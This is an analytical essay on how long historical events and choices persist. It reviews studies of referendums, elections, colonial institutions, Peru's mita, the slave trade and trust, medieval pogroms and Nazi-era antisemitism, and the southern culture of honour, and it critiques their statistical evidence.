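Supporters' persistence explains much of why 40% of failed proposals were in place a century later. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on preserving land and found that places where a proposal narrowly failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed. Comparing later outcomes therefore mixes the effect of the first vote with the effects of later votes, as *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains.

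The 40-point estimate suits a donor who is considering helping an existing campaign win, because it accounts for the second attempts that would happen anyway. Someone considering proposing a policy that nobody else is pursuing needs a different estimate, since without them there may be no second attempt. Freitas-Groff put this effect at about 60 percentage points, using a method that economists developed for school-spending votes. The calculation assumes that passing a proposal has the same effect on the first try as on any later one, which he regards as a strong assumption.

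That larger figure is more relevant to the early-leverage argument, because its supporters want to raise questions that others are neglecting. But it describes only successful campaigns, so a campaigner also has to allow for the chance of losing. The study does not measure how much money or effort it takes to win.

### Close elections fade faster

The effect of electing a person wears off much sooner than the effect of passing a law. Fowler and Hall used US House elections from 1946 to 2010 to compare districts that a Republican narrowly won with districts that a Democrat narrowly won. A narrow Republican win made the party 49 percentage points more likely to win the next election, two years later. The effect was 34 points at the second election after that win, 24 at the third and 9 at the fifth. The half-life was therefore about two years, compared with about 50 years for a policy.

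The early drop slows here as well. If each election affected only the next one, an effect of 49 points should shrink to 24 by the second election (0.49 × 0.49), but it was actually 34. Fowler and Hall think the advantage of holding office grows with seniority. Effects lasted longer in other chambers. In the Senate, where terms are six years, one close result still influenced which party held the seat more than three decades later.

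The winners made a difference while they stayed in office. In the House, a narrowly elected Republican was 39 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than a Democrat from a similar district, and legislators did not move towards their district's views over time. But the effect depended on the same people continuing to run. It faded much faster in state legislatures with term limits, and it lasted longer after races with no incumbent, where candidates tend to be younger. Most laws don't need to be renewed the way a politician needs to be re-elected, and they stay in force until someone makes the effort to repeal them.

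## Colonial institutions and the slave trade

The state laws in Freitas-Groff's study could last simply because nobody repealed them. Colonial rule is a harder test of persistence, because governments deliberately ended it. Any effect on people born long afterwards must have outlasted the colonial institutions. Economists have looked for such effects in the incomes of former colonies, the living standards of Peruvian villages, and how much Africans trust one another.

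### Settler mortality and modern income

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson try to explain why some former colonies are much richer than others. They describe two extremes of colonial rule. In places such as the Congo, Europeans set up extractive states, which existed mainly to send resources to the coloniser and gave little protection to private property. In Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, Europeans settled in large numbers and wanted the property rights and limits on government they knew from home.

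Comparing institutions with incomes cannot show which causes which, since rich countries can afford better institutions. As an instrumental variable for institutions, the three economists used the death rate among early Europeans in each colony. They proposed this chain:

settler mortality → European settlement → early institutions → current institutions → current income

Europeans at the time knew these death rates and acted on them. A British committee considered sending convicts to an island up the Gambia River, but decided that the death rate there would be too high even for convicts. Britain sent them to Australia instead.

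The instrument fails if the same diseases keep countries poor in ways that don't involve institutions. The economists reply that malaria and yellow fever, which caused most European deaths in the tropics, were much less dangerous to local adults, who had usually acquired immunity as children. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops in the same army. But malaria can harm an economy without killing adults, and the estimated effect of institutions shrank by about a quarter when the economists controlled for how common malaria was in 1994.

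"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" (2001) uses data for 64 former colonies. It measures institutions with an index from 0 to 10 of how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. It first predicts each country's index from the logarithm of settler mortality, then relates the predicted index to the logarithm of income per person in 1995. The estimated coefficient is 0.94, so one extra point on the index multiplies income by about 2.6. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8. By this estimate, institutions as good as Chile's would raise Nigeria's income about sevenfold at most, but Chile was more than 11 times as rich. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2000, institutions explain about three quarters of the income differences between former colonies.

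These are large effects of *current* institutions. The link between early and current institutions is weaker. Limits on rulers' power in 1900 explain only 20% of the variation in the modern index. Among African countries alone, the effect of institutions on income was no longer statistically significant on the economists' main measure. The economists also deny that colonial policy fixed institutions permanently, citing Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that gained from changing theirs.

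Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that extraction could continue after the colonisers left because limits on government are hard to create, so a new ruling group that inherits an extractive state may prefer to use it. A small group is more tempted, because each member gets a larger share. Spain's monopolies and trade regulations in Latin America survived independence for most of the nineteenth century, and local elites collected the profits. Guatemala had forced labour until 1945.

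### The dispute over the death rates

The mortality data are patchy. David Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development: An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*, found that the economists had given 36 of the 64 countries death rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. In the original data, eight Latin American countries, from Mexico to Uruguay, have the same rate of 71 deaths per thousand, and Angola, Uganda and Burkina Faso share a rate of 280. Albouy also objected that the economists had mixed death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of them on campaign, in ways that favoured their theory.

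To see why this matters, it helps to write the estimate as a ratio:

effect of institutions on income = (effect of mortality on income) / (effect of mortality on institutions)

In the original data, a one-unit rise in log mortality goes with a fall of about 0.57 in log income and 0.61 in the index of institutions. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimated effect of institutions on log income, roughly 0.94 for each point on the index. Albouy found that, after various corrections, mortality no longer reliably predicted institutions. The true denominator could therefore be close to zero, where a small error can make the ratio almost any size, so he considered the estimate of 0.94 unreliable.

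In their reply, Acemoglu and colleagues objected that Albouy had dropped all the data from Latin America and much of it from Africa, almost 60% of the total. That leaves fewer than 30 countries, and a real relationship can easily lose statistical significance in a sample that small. Albouy's criticism therefore does not show that colonial institutions had no effect. But if he is right about the borrowed figures, the original study did not have 64 independent observations, and its margin of error was too narrow.

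The 2001 paper also estimates the effect of institutions on income without the disputed death rates, using whether a country had ever had yellow fever instead, and gets 0.91. This is somewhat reassuring, but yellow fever predicts institutions less well than mortality did, and with either measure, disease might affect income other than through institutions. The evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

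Even if the estimate is right, it is evidence that institutions affect incomes, but poor evidence that a wiser or kinder founder in the same place would have chosen differently. The instrument works because disease influenced what colonisers did, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that it mattered little which European power had colonised a country once they accounted for mortality.

### Reversal of fortune

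*Reversal of Fortune*, a 2002 companion paper by the same economists, found that the colonised countries that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor. There are no income statistics for 1500, so the economists used urbanisation and population density as signs of prosperity. The reversal counts against the theory that geography makes some countries poor, because these countries had the same geography when they were relatively rich.

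Their explanation is that rich, crowded places gave colonisers something to extract, while poorer, emptier places attracted settlers who built protections for property. *Time-varying persistence*, an article on Broadstreet, a blog about history and political economy, explains that these protections became important for a country's income only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when industrialisation made investment more rewarding. A researcher who compared 1500 with 1650 might therefore have found that rich places stayed rich, whereas comparing 1500 with 1995 shows that they became relatively poor.

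If this account is right, an early choice can persist while its effect reverses. The sugar islands of the Caribbean were once among the most prosperous places on earth, and later fell far behind. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to do good through early influence, because a founder could set up an institution that lasts for centuries and does good for the first 150 years, and still be wrong about its long-run effects.

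Such reversals are not the usual pattern, though. Hans-Joachim Voth's survey *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020) notes that, across countries in general, income in 1500 explains 20% of the variation in income in 1998, and richer places have tended to stay richer. Regions within Latin America that were once prosperous have also usually remained so.

### Forced labour in Peru

Comparing villages in one region avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries. From 1573 to 1812, Spain ran a forced labour system called the mita in Peru and Bolivia. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mines at Huancavelica, which produced mercury for refining silver. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages well below what they needed to live on.

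Every community inside a fixed boundary owed the same share of its men, and those outside were exempt. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used this boundary for a regression discontinuity. Freitas-Groff applied the same method to close referendums, using a proposal's share of the vote where Dell used a district's location.

Officials drew the boundary around communities close to the mines and high in the mountains, because they thought only highlanders could survive hard labour at 4,000 metres. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where the land and the people differ on either side. Dell therefore left those parts out and studied a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are similar on both sides. She also checked tax records from 1572, the year before the mita began. Spanish inspectors had set each district's tax by what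 they thought it could pay, and the rates were about the same inside and outside the boundary.

In 2001, nearly two centuries after the mita was abolished, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25% less than Dell estimates they would have otherwise. Stunting (being far shorter than normal for one's age, often because of poor nutrition) was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren aged six to nine. The regional average was 40%. The stunting result is firmer because it comes from the heights of more than 100,000 children. The consumption survey covered only about a quarter of the districts, and in Dell's most flexible model the consumption gap was about as large but not statistically significant.

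Dell then searched colonial and later records for the reasons, starting with land. Owners of haciendas, large estates with a resident workforce, competed with the mines for labour, so Spain restricted haciendas in mita districts and protected communal land instead. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than Dell estimates it would have had without the mita. When Peru became independent in 1821, it abolished communal ownership but did not give peasants enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners took peasants' land through the courts or by violence, and the mita districts had decades of rebellion and cattle theft.

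Landowners outside the boundary had secure property and political connections, and they successfully lobbied for roads. Peru broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads are still there. Dell estimates that the mita has left districts inside the boundary with about 30 metres less regional road per square kilometre, a large gap given that those districts average only 20 metres. Farmers in them are also less likely to sell any crops at market.

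The large estates were on the more prosperous side of the boundary, which is surprising because many economists had blamed such estates for Latin America's poverty. Dell argues that peasants without large landowners did not become secure smallholders, because the state took their labour and failed to protect their land. She does not claim that the landowners meant well. Her explanation is less certain than the rest of her argument. Comparing the two sides of the boundary measures the effect of the mita as a whole, but the claim that landowners brought roads, and that roads raised incomes, depends on her reading of the historical evidence.

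Migration is another possible channel. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru's mining mita*, found that mita districts now have 47% fewer surnames than districts outside, which suggests that few newcomers settled there. Many men also fled to escape the mines. If those who left were healthier or more skilled, and passed these advantages on, part of today's gap would reflect who left rather than what happened to those who stayed. Dell could not rule this out, but she did show that recent migration does not explain the gap.

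Some of the mita's effects have faded. In 1876, when only 3.6% of people in the region could read or write, literacy was about 2 percentage points lower in mita districts. Dell found little evidence of a gap in schooling by 2001, probably because almost all Peruvian children now have access to a school. If the government built roads as widely as schools, it might remove much of the mita's remaining effect.

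### Slave raids and mistrust

The mita's effects seem to have persisted partly through roads and land titles, but people can also inherit attitudes. Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades are poorer today. In his review of persistence studies, Sevilla puts the standardised effect at −0.49, but warns that studies this small tend to overstate effects, in this case perhaps threefold. When he controlled for how prosperous the countries were before colonisation, the causal effect disappeared.

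Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, examined one way the trade might have done lasting damage, which was by making people less trusting. Early on, most captives came from wars and large raids, but later people increasingly kidnapped one another or tricked one another into slavery. In the 1840s a German missionary, Sigismund Koelle, asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40% said they had been kidnapped, and almost 20% said relatives or friends had sold them. In such conditions suspicion helped people stay safe, and parents may have taught it to their children.

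The two researchers combined estimates of how many people the traders took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents said how much they trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, and members of their own and other ethnic groups. Members of the groups that lost the most people were less trusting on all five questions, though the standardised effects were modest, at roughly −0.10 to −0.16. By the researchers' figures, slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

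Less trusting groups may have been more willing to sell people in the first place. To account for this possibility, Nunn and Wantchekon used a group's historical distance from the coast as an instrument, since traders took more people from groups near the sea, and the effect remained. They also found that people near the coast were not less trusting in parts of Asia and Europe, where there was no comparable slave trade.

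People may also be less trusting because the trade damaged local courts and government, so that those around them really are less trustworthy. Separating this from inherited mistrust requires two measures of exposure for each person:

trust = a + b₁ × (exposure of ancestors' ethnic group) + b₂ × (exposure of current location) + controls + error

The two measures are the same for anyone living in their group's traditional homeland, so the comparison depends on people who live elsewhere. Suppose two women live in the same town, and slave traders took many people from one woman's ethnic group and few from the other's. They have the same council, police and neighbours, so if the first woman is less trusting, the difference probably comes from something her family brought with it. If two members of one group live in towns with different histories, a difference in their trust points to local conditions.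 Nunn and Wantchekon found that both inherited and local effects matter, but the inherited effect is at least twice as strong.

A second test suggests a smaller role for inheritance. When the researchers accounted for what people thought of their local council's performance, honesty and willingness to listen, the slave trade's effect on trust in the council fell by almost half. The inherited part may also be genetic rather than cultural. If traders found trusting people easier to capture, and trust is partly genetic, the groups they raided would be less trusting today even if parents had not taught their children to distrust others. Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data. Sevilla suspects that similarities between neighbouring groups may also have inflated the result.

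The effect may still be disappearing. The researchers mention a study of Germany after reunification, which estimated that the differences in political attitudes produced by 45 years of division between East and West would take another 20 to 40 years to vanish. The slave trades lasted more than 400 years and ended only about a century before the survey. If attitudes take longer to recover from a longer shock, a century may not be enough.

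### The history in between

Many historians distrust studies that link one distant date directly to the present. The economic historian Gareth Austin called this the "compression of history" when criticising the reversal-of-fortune argument. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, value this kind of research but repeat the objection, saying that some of its best-known examples have vague mechanisms and overlook times when institutions changed. The settler-mortality study is vulnerable to this criticism because its main checkpoint between colonisation and the 1980s is 1900, and it gives every country that was still a colony then the lowest possible score for its institutions.

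One reply is that skipping the intermediate years does not necessarily bias the estimate. If the districts on either side of the mita boundary were alike in 1572, later events that the mita caused are part of its effect, whether or not anyone describes them. Voth concludes that persistence is real, but agrees that researchers should now study its mechanisms and the conditions under which it breaks down.

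Dell's study gives a fuller account by measuring land ownership in 1689, around 1845, in 1940 and in 1994. The share of rural people living on haciendas nearly doubled between 1845 and 1940, and the gap between mita and other districts narrowed. By 1994 land ownership was somewhat more equal outside the old mita boundary, where the large estates had been, because there was more estate land there to redistribute in the reforms of the 1970s.

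Judging the influence of early decisions also requires looking at the years in between. The mita districts might have done much better if Peru had given peasants enforceable land titles. A reformer in 1821, two and a half centuries after the mita began, may have had as much influence over the region's future as the officials who designed it. Using a regression to link 1573 directly to 2001 means attributing the whole gap to the decision to create the mita.

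### What the colonisers wanted

The evidence that a choice lasted is strongest for the mita, although only its effects lasted, since the institution itself ended in 1812. Whether things could have gone differently depends on whether we consider a single village or silver mining as a whole. Officials estimated how many conscripts they needed to restore silver production to its level in the 1550s, and this largely determined how many districts they included. A slightly different estimate could have spared a village near the boundary, but it is much harder to imagine Spain leaving the richest silver deposits in its empire unmined.

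The colonisers did not intend the effects that lasted. Spain wanted silver, and the mita supplied miners for nearly 240 years, until the deposits ran low. The poverty it left behind was a by-product that benefited nobody in Madrid. Slave traders wanted captives and had no interest in how the trade would affect Africans' trust in their neighbours, an effect still present in 2005. Some independent rulers continued colonial policies of extraction, but they kept the proceeds themselves. Even the settler colonies only partly followed their founders' plans. Britain sent convicts to Australia to get rid of them, and the settlers themselves demanded jury trials and elections, which the British government at first resisted.

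Hardly anyone could have foreseen these effects in detail. Spanish officials knew that forced mining could devastate a population, since it had already done so in the Caribbean. But some of the lasting damage came through the limits on haciendas, which looked protective. Someone in 1573 who cared about the villagers would probably have welcomed those limits, and could not have guessed that they would leave the villagers' descendants with fewer roads. The same person would have been right to oppose the forced labour, for reasons that were obvious at the time.

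## Medieval pogroms and antisemitism in Germany

The mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon measured in Africa had lasted for about a century after the slave trades ended. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, argue that hatred of Jews lasted six centuries in some German towns. They found that towns whose residents killed Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s than towns with no such attack.

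### The attacks of 1348–50

The plague killed between a third and half of Europe's population. Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and the accusation spread from town to town as torturers extracted confessions. The medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared it false and the pope intervened, but people in many towns murdered the Jews who lived there anyway.

Voigtländer and Voth took most of their medieval evidence from *Germania Judaica*, a scholarly history of Jewish settlement in Germany, and left out doubtful cases. That gave them 325 towns with a Jewish community in both the fourteenth century and the interwar years. Pogroms took place in 235 of them, or 72%.

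The two economists treat a pogrom as a sign of existing hostility, not the cause of later hostility. City councils and princes often tried to protect Jews, but popular pressure overcame them. In Basel, citizens marched to the city hall and made the council swear to burn the Jews. On this view, fewer people probably wanted a pogrom in towns that didn't have one.

But a pogrom is an imperfect measure of how much a town's residents hated Jews, because political and economic conditions also influenced persecution. Finley and Koyama (2018), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, found that persecution was more intense in imperial free cities and under bishops and archbishops than in communities governed by the emperor. They suggest that rival authorities were competing for the profits of Jewish moneylending. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, found that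 a severe plague was less likely to lead to persecution where Jews and Christians depended on each other economically.

### The same towns six centuries later

After Germany's defeat in 1918, right-wing groups blamed Jews for it, and violence against Jews became more common. Voigtländer and Voth compared the towns on six measures:

| Measure | No medieval pogrom | Medieval pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
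| Vote for the German People's Freedom Party, 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Vote for the Nazi Party, 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people, 1935–38 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns with an attack on a synagogue, November 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| Known deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |

The German People's Freedom Party took much of the Nazi vote in 1924, while the Nazi Party was banned. *Der Stürmer* was the most antisemitic of the Nazi newspapers, and many of its readers' letters denounced neighbours who were still friendly with Jews.

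The ratio in the first row is the largest, but it is based on few events. Only 20 of the 320 towns with data had a violent attack in the 1920s, and 19 of those had had a medieval pogrom. If medieval pogroms made no difference, we would expect five or six of the 20 to be towns without one. Even so, 213 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack in the 1920s.

The gaps in the table could reflect other differences between the towns, so Voigtländer and Voth controlled for population and the shares of Jews and Protestants. The Nazi vote in 1928 was still 1.4 percentage points higher in towns with a medieval pogrom, a large difference when the average was 3.6%. They also combined the six measures into an index based on the pattern the measures have most in common. Towns with a medieval pogrom scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on it.

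Their most persuasive comparison matches each town that had a pogrom with the two nearest towns that had none, typically about 20 miles away. Wertheim and Königheim, for example, are 6.4 miles apart. Wertheim had a medieval pogrom and gave the Nazis 8.1% of its vote in 1928, while Königheim had none and gave them 1.6%. Across all the matched towns, a medieval pogrom raised the chance of an attack in the 1920s by 8 percentage points and the Nazi vote by 1.2 points.

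Towns with a medieval pogrom seem to have been more antisemitic, rather than just more right-wing or more violent. A split in the nationalist DNVP helps to separate antisemitism from right-wing politics. In 1922 the party expelled several of its most outspoken antisemites, who formed the German People's Freedom Party with an otherwise similar programme. In 1924 the new party did somewhat better in towns with a medieval pogrom, while the DNVP's vote was 2.7 points lower there. The Communist vote was about the same in both groups of towns. Areas with more violent crime before the First World War scored higher on the index of antisemitism, but accounting for crime did not change the effect of a medieval pogrom.

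### Hatred in towns without Jews

For much of the time between the two periods, many of these towns had almost no Jews. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, major towns expelled their remaining Jews, and by 1550 Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany. Jews did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. By 1933 they made up about the same share of the population in both groups of towns, so they do not seem to have avoided towns with a history of pogroms.

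If the hostility survived, people must have passed it on without meeting the people they hated. Voigtländer and Voth's explanation starts with how rarely people moved. Newcomers made up about 2% of a typical town's population in each generation before 1820, and perhaps 10% afterwards. Over 16 generations at the lower rate and three at the higher one, the share of residents whose families had been there since 1350 would be about

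0.98^16 × 0.90^3 ≈ 0.53

or just over half. Most of the towns were small, and people seldom married outsiders, so children grew up among families who had lived there for centuries.

Religion and local custom may have taught people antisemitic beliefs. Passion plays often blamed Jews for the death of Jesus, and some churches displayed sculptures of Jews in obscene poses with a pig. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. In *Hate Over the Very Long Term*, a popular account of the research in History News Network, the economists point out that Christians had to hold some view of Jews whether or not any lived nearby, because the question of who was responsible for Jesus's death was once central to their faith.

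This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. The sculptures appear only in towns that had a medieval pogrom, but in just 5.5% of those. Nobody recorded what parents told their children. If the explanation is right, the attitude survived without any obvious benefit to families, whereas inherited mistrust in Africa had once helped people avoid kidnappers.

### Trade and newcomers

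Medieval pogroms did not predict later antisemitism everywhere. The link was roughly zero among the 36 towns in the sample that belonged to the Hanseatic League, a group of trading cities concentrated in northern Germany. Even the Hanseatic towns that had attacked their Jews in the Middle Ages were no more antisemitic than other towns by the 1920s. In the south, the link was weaker in towns with signs of openness to trade, such as a market charter or a navigable river. Those southern towns were still about as antisemitic on average as their neighbours, so trade there seems to have weakened the link with the past without making people more tolerant overall.

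The link also weakened in cities that grew quickly between 1750 and 1933. These cities grew through migration rather than high birth rates, so a large share of their residents came from families with no connection to the town's past. Industry had little separate effect on the link once Voigtländer and Voth accounted for growth.

The link between medieval pogroms and later antisemitism was no stronger in rugged country or far from larger cities. This does not fit the idea that contact with outsiders reduces hostility, since isolated towns should then have stayed hostile longest. In *Persistence*, Sevilla warns that the samples are probably too small for reliable comparisons of this kind. The growth result, for instance, depends on only 110 cities.

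Evidence from India points the same way but is also uncertain. Saumitra Jha's 2013 study, which Sevilla reviews, found that former medieval ports had fewer Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950 than similar towns. Muslim merchants had given Hindus access to overseas trade that Hindus could not easily take over, so both groups had reasons to cooperate. When Jha used natural harbours as an instrument for medieval ports, the estimate stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

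### The riots of 1819

The largest wave of anti-Jewish violence between the two periods was the Hep-Hep riots of 1819, which broke out over proposals to give Jews equal rights. If local hatred had persisted, the riots should have been more common in towns that had medieval pogroms. Voigtländer and Voth recorded riots in 6.0% of those towns and 1.1% of the others. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

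Sevilla considers this link very weak and the overall pattern strange. One explanation is that the hostility lay dormant until something made violence more acceptable, as the plague did in 1348 and defeat did in 1918. He can't rule this out but finds it unconvincing. The link between the fourteenth and twentieth centuries may instead have arisen partly by chance. When he corrected for the economists having tested six outcomes, only the result for attacks in the 1920s remained statistically significant, and it would have lost significance if they had tested a seventh.

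The 1819 figures do not clearly favour either reading. They imply riots in about 14 of 235 towns with a medieval pogrom and one of 90 without, close to the 19 of 232 and one of 88 for the 1920s. A modest, lasting link could have produced both results. The dormant-attitude theory also does not easily explain the 1819 figures, because dormant hostility should surface during a wave of riots against Jews.

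Dormancy is more useful for explaining the Nazi vote. The gap between the two groups of towns was about the same size in 1930 as in 1928, though less precisely estimated, and it had disappeared by 1933. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to the Nazis toning down their antisemitism after 1928 and winning millions of voters for other reasons. This is reasonable, since the party's vote in 1933 is a weaker measure of hatred of Jews than its vote in 1928. But a theory in which attitudes can become hidden and then return is hard to disprove unless researchers specify in advance the conditions for their return. It also makes it hard to know when an attitude has ended, because one that has not been visible for a century could still return.

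### The argument over Bavaria

Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, argue that a few unusual towns produced the main results. In 16 towns, the Nazi vote in 1928 was especially far from what the original model predicts, and 14 of those towns were in Bavaria. When they estimated the effect on the median vote, which extreme cases influence less, the effect fell from 1.4 points to 0.3 and was no longer significant. The effect on the combined index fell from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.06. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion explain the results better than medieval hatred does.

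Voigtländer and Voth had already answered a 2023 draft of this critique in *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, a page on Voth's website. They re-ran their analysis without Bavaria and concluded that the estimates "barely change". That is true for synagogue attacks, letters and deportations. But the effect on the 1928 Nazi vote halved to 0.7 points, the effect on attacks in the 1920s fell from 6.1 to 4.6 points, and neither was still statistically significant. They reply that removing more than 70 towns is bound to widen the margins of error, and that a result can lose significance without differing reliably from the original. This is a good defence of the result for the 1920s attacks, but a weaker one for the Nazi vote.

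Voigtländer and Voth have a better case on deportations. Guinnane and Hoffman showed that the link between medieval pogroms and deportations loses statistical significance without a control for the number of Jews in each town, which they call superfluous. But the number of people the Nazis could deport from a town depended on how many Jews lived there. Removing the control also barely changed the estimate, from 0.142 to 0.135, and mainly made it less precise.

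The comparison of neighbouring towns counts against a purely regional explanation, since towns 20 miles apart usually share a region's politics. Still, given the critique, the link with the Nazi vote may come from strong persistence of antisemitism in a few places rather than a general tendency across Germany.

### The recoding dispute of 2026

Joseph Francis used large language models to recode the historical sources and argued that the original results were fragile and depended on doubtful coding choices. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that his version changes roughly 8% of the codings and overturns none of their conclusions. They write that even on his data, most of the individual outcomes remain significant, and that the combined index and the comparison of nearby towns, which he did not report, still show highly significant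 persistence. They also say that his coding is full of linguistic and historical mistakes.

When events are rare, small changes in coding can change the results a lot. Suppose a closer reading of the sources showed that three of the 19 towns recorded as having both a medieval pogrom and an attack in the 1920s had no medieval pogrom. The rate of attacks would then be 7.0% in towns with a medieval pogrom and 4.4% in towns without one, instead of 8.2% and 1.1%. The index and the comparison of nearby towns draw on more information, so Francis's critics have good reason to emphasise them.

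But the index itself is disputed. Guinnane and Hoffman found that it mostly reflects the votes of 1924 and 1928 and is uncorrelated with letters, deportations and synagogue attacks. If one underlying attitude explained all six measures, towns that scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. Voigtländer and Voth's own figures show only weak links between deportations and the other five measures. So even if their calculations on Francis's data are correct, the index may not be a broad measure of antisemitism.

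The two sides also disagree about what individual entries in the sources mean. Further regressions cannot settle that, so historians who know the sources would have to check the disputed towns one by one. Even if Francis's coding contains errors, the original coding could still be wrong, particularly for towns classed as peaceful because no record of an attack survives.

### Persistence without a founder

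There is moderate evidence that differences in hostility between towns lasted, but antisemitism in Germany as a whole rose and fell over the same centuries. More than nine in ten towns that had a medieval pogrom saw no violent attack in the 1920s, so a pogrom was a poor guide to whether a particular town would later see violence.

The study cannot show whether the pogroms themselves made later hatred worse. Towns that attacked Jews during the plague had also attacked them somewhat more often before 1347, although that difference is not statistically significant. If the hostility predated the plague, a council that prevented a pogrom in 1349 might have saved hundreds of lives without making the town any more tolerant in 1928.

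Hatred of Jews in Germany seems to have led to more hatred of Jews, so the effect resembles its cause more closely than in the colonial cases, where Spain's demand for silver led to bad roads. Historians disagree about whether the later hatred was the same as the earlier one. Ellmers (2026), in *Kulturelle Konstante oder Bruch*, reviews the usual contrasts, such as the one between religious hostility, which allowed Jews to convert, and racial doctrine, which did not. He finds these contrasts only partly convincing and proposes a position between continuity and a complete break.

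Nobody in 1349 could have foreseen the Nazi Party or tried to influence it. Some people did want their hostility to outlive them, as Deggendorf's annual celebration shows, but no founder designed the pattern across hundreds of towns. Each generation had to teach the hostility again, and it weakened where enough newcomers arrived. The German case therefore gives some evidence that a hostile attitude can last for centuries, but very little evidence that a planner could choose an attitude and make it last.

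## Honour and violence in herding societies and the American South

Hatred of Jews seems to have lasted in some German towns without helping the families who passed it on, but codes of honour may have begun with a practical purpose. Herders are more exposed to theft than crop farmers, because thieves can drive off a herd overnight but can't take a field. Where courts and sheriffs are weak, a herder's best protection is a reputation for hitting back, even over small insults, because a man who ignores an insult may seem likely to ignore a theft too. Anthropologists call a society with such norms a culture of honour.

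In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen used this idea to explain why the American South is more violent than the North. Many settlers of the southern backcountry came from Ulster and the Scottish borders, where people kept livestock and had lived with war and weak government for centuries. On the American frontier, law enforcement was often corrupt or too far away to help. According to a North Carolina proverb, every man "should be sheriff on his own hearth". The frontier has gone and few southerners now herd animals, but Nisbett and Cohen think the norm survived because men who ignore an insult still lose standing among their peers.

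### Insults in a Michigan corridor

White men in the South commit more homicides than white men in the North, but the excess is in killings that grow out of arguments, not in those committed during robberies or burglaries. In surveys, southern white men are no more likely to approve of violence in general, but they are more likely to approve of it in self-defence or in response to an insult. This pattern fits an explanation based on honour better than one based on heat or poverty, which should raise other kinds of violence too.

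*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments that tested whether southerners also react differently to insults. The subjects were white male students at the University of Michigan, and each walked down a corridor on an errand. An actor bumped into some of them and called them an "asshole", while the others made the same walk without the insult.

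The first experiment had 83 students. Observers judged that 85% of the insulted southerners were at least as angry as they were amused, compared with 35% of the insulted northerners. The students then finished a story in which a man sees a rival trying to kiss his fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20% of those who had not. The insult made no significant difference to northerners' endings. It also had no effect on how southerners completed neutral stories or read emotions in photographs.

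In the second experiment, with 173 students, the psychologists tested saliva before and after the walk for cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is linked to aggression and competition.

| Average rise | Southerners, insult | Southerners, no insult | Northerners, insult | Northerners, no insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

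These are the best-known results, but they are weaker than they look. Cohen and colleagues compared insulted southerners with the other three groups taken together, and that difference was statistically significant. A stricter test would ask whether the insult had a larger effect on southerners than on northerners. For cortisol, the difference between the two effects is

(79 − 42) − (33 − 39) = 43 percentage points

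and for testosterone it is 6 points. Responses varied so much from one man to the next that, on a rough calculation from the published figures, neither difference would be significant.

The third experiment, with 148 students, gave a firmer result. After the insult, a second actor, 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds, walked straight at the student down a corridor with room for only one of them. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way when he was 108 inches away, but insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. Northerners gave way at 75 inches if they had not been insulted and at 59 inches if they had. The insult's effect was therefore about 55 inches larger for southerners, a difference that would probably pass the stricter test.

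Some results did not fit the theory. If reputation is what matters, an insult in front of witnesses should provoke a stronger reaction than one in private, but witnesses made almost no difference to how the students behaved. The psychologists attribute this to the witnesses being strangers whom the students would never see again. The later experiments also did not reliably reproduce the difference in visible anger, perhaps because the students were chewing gum for the saliva test and had been told not to talk.

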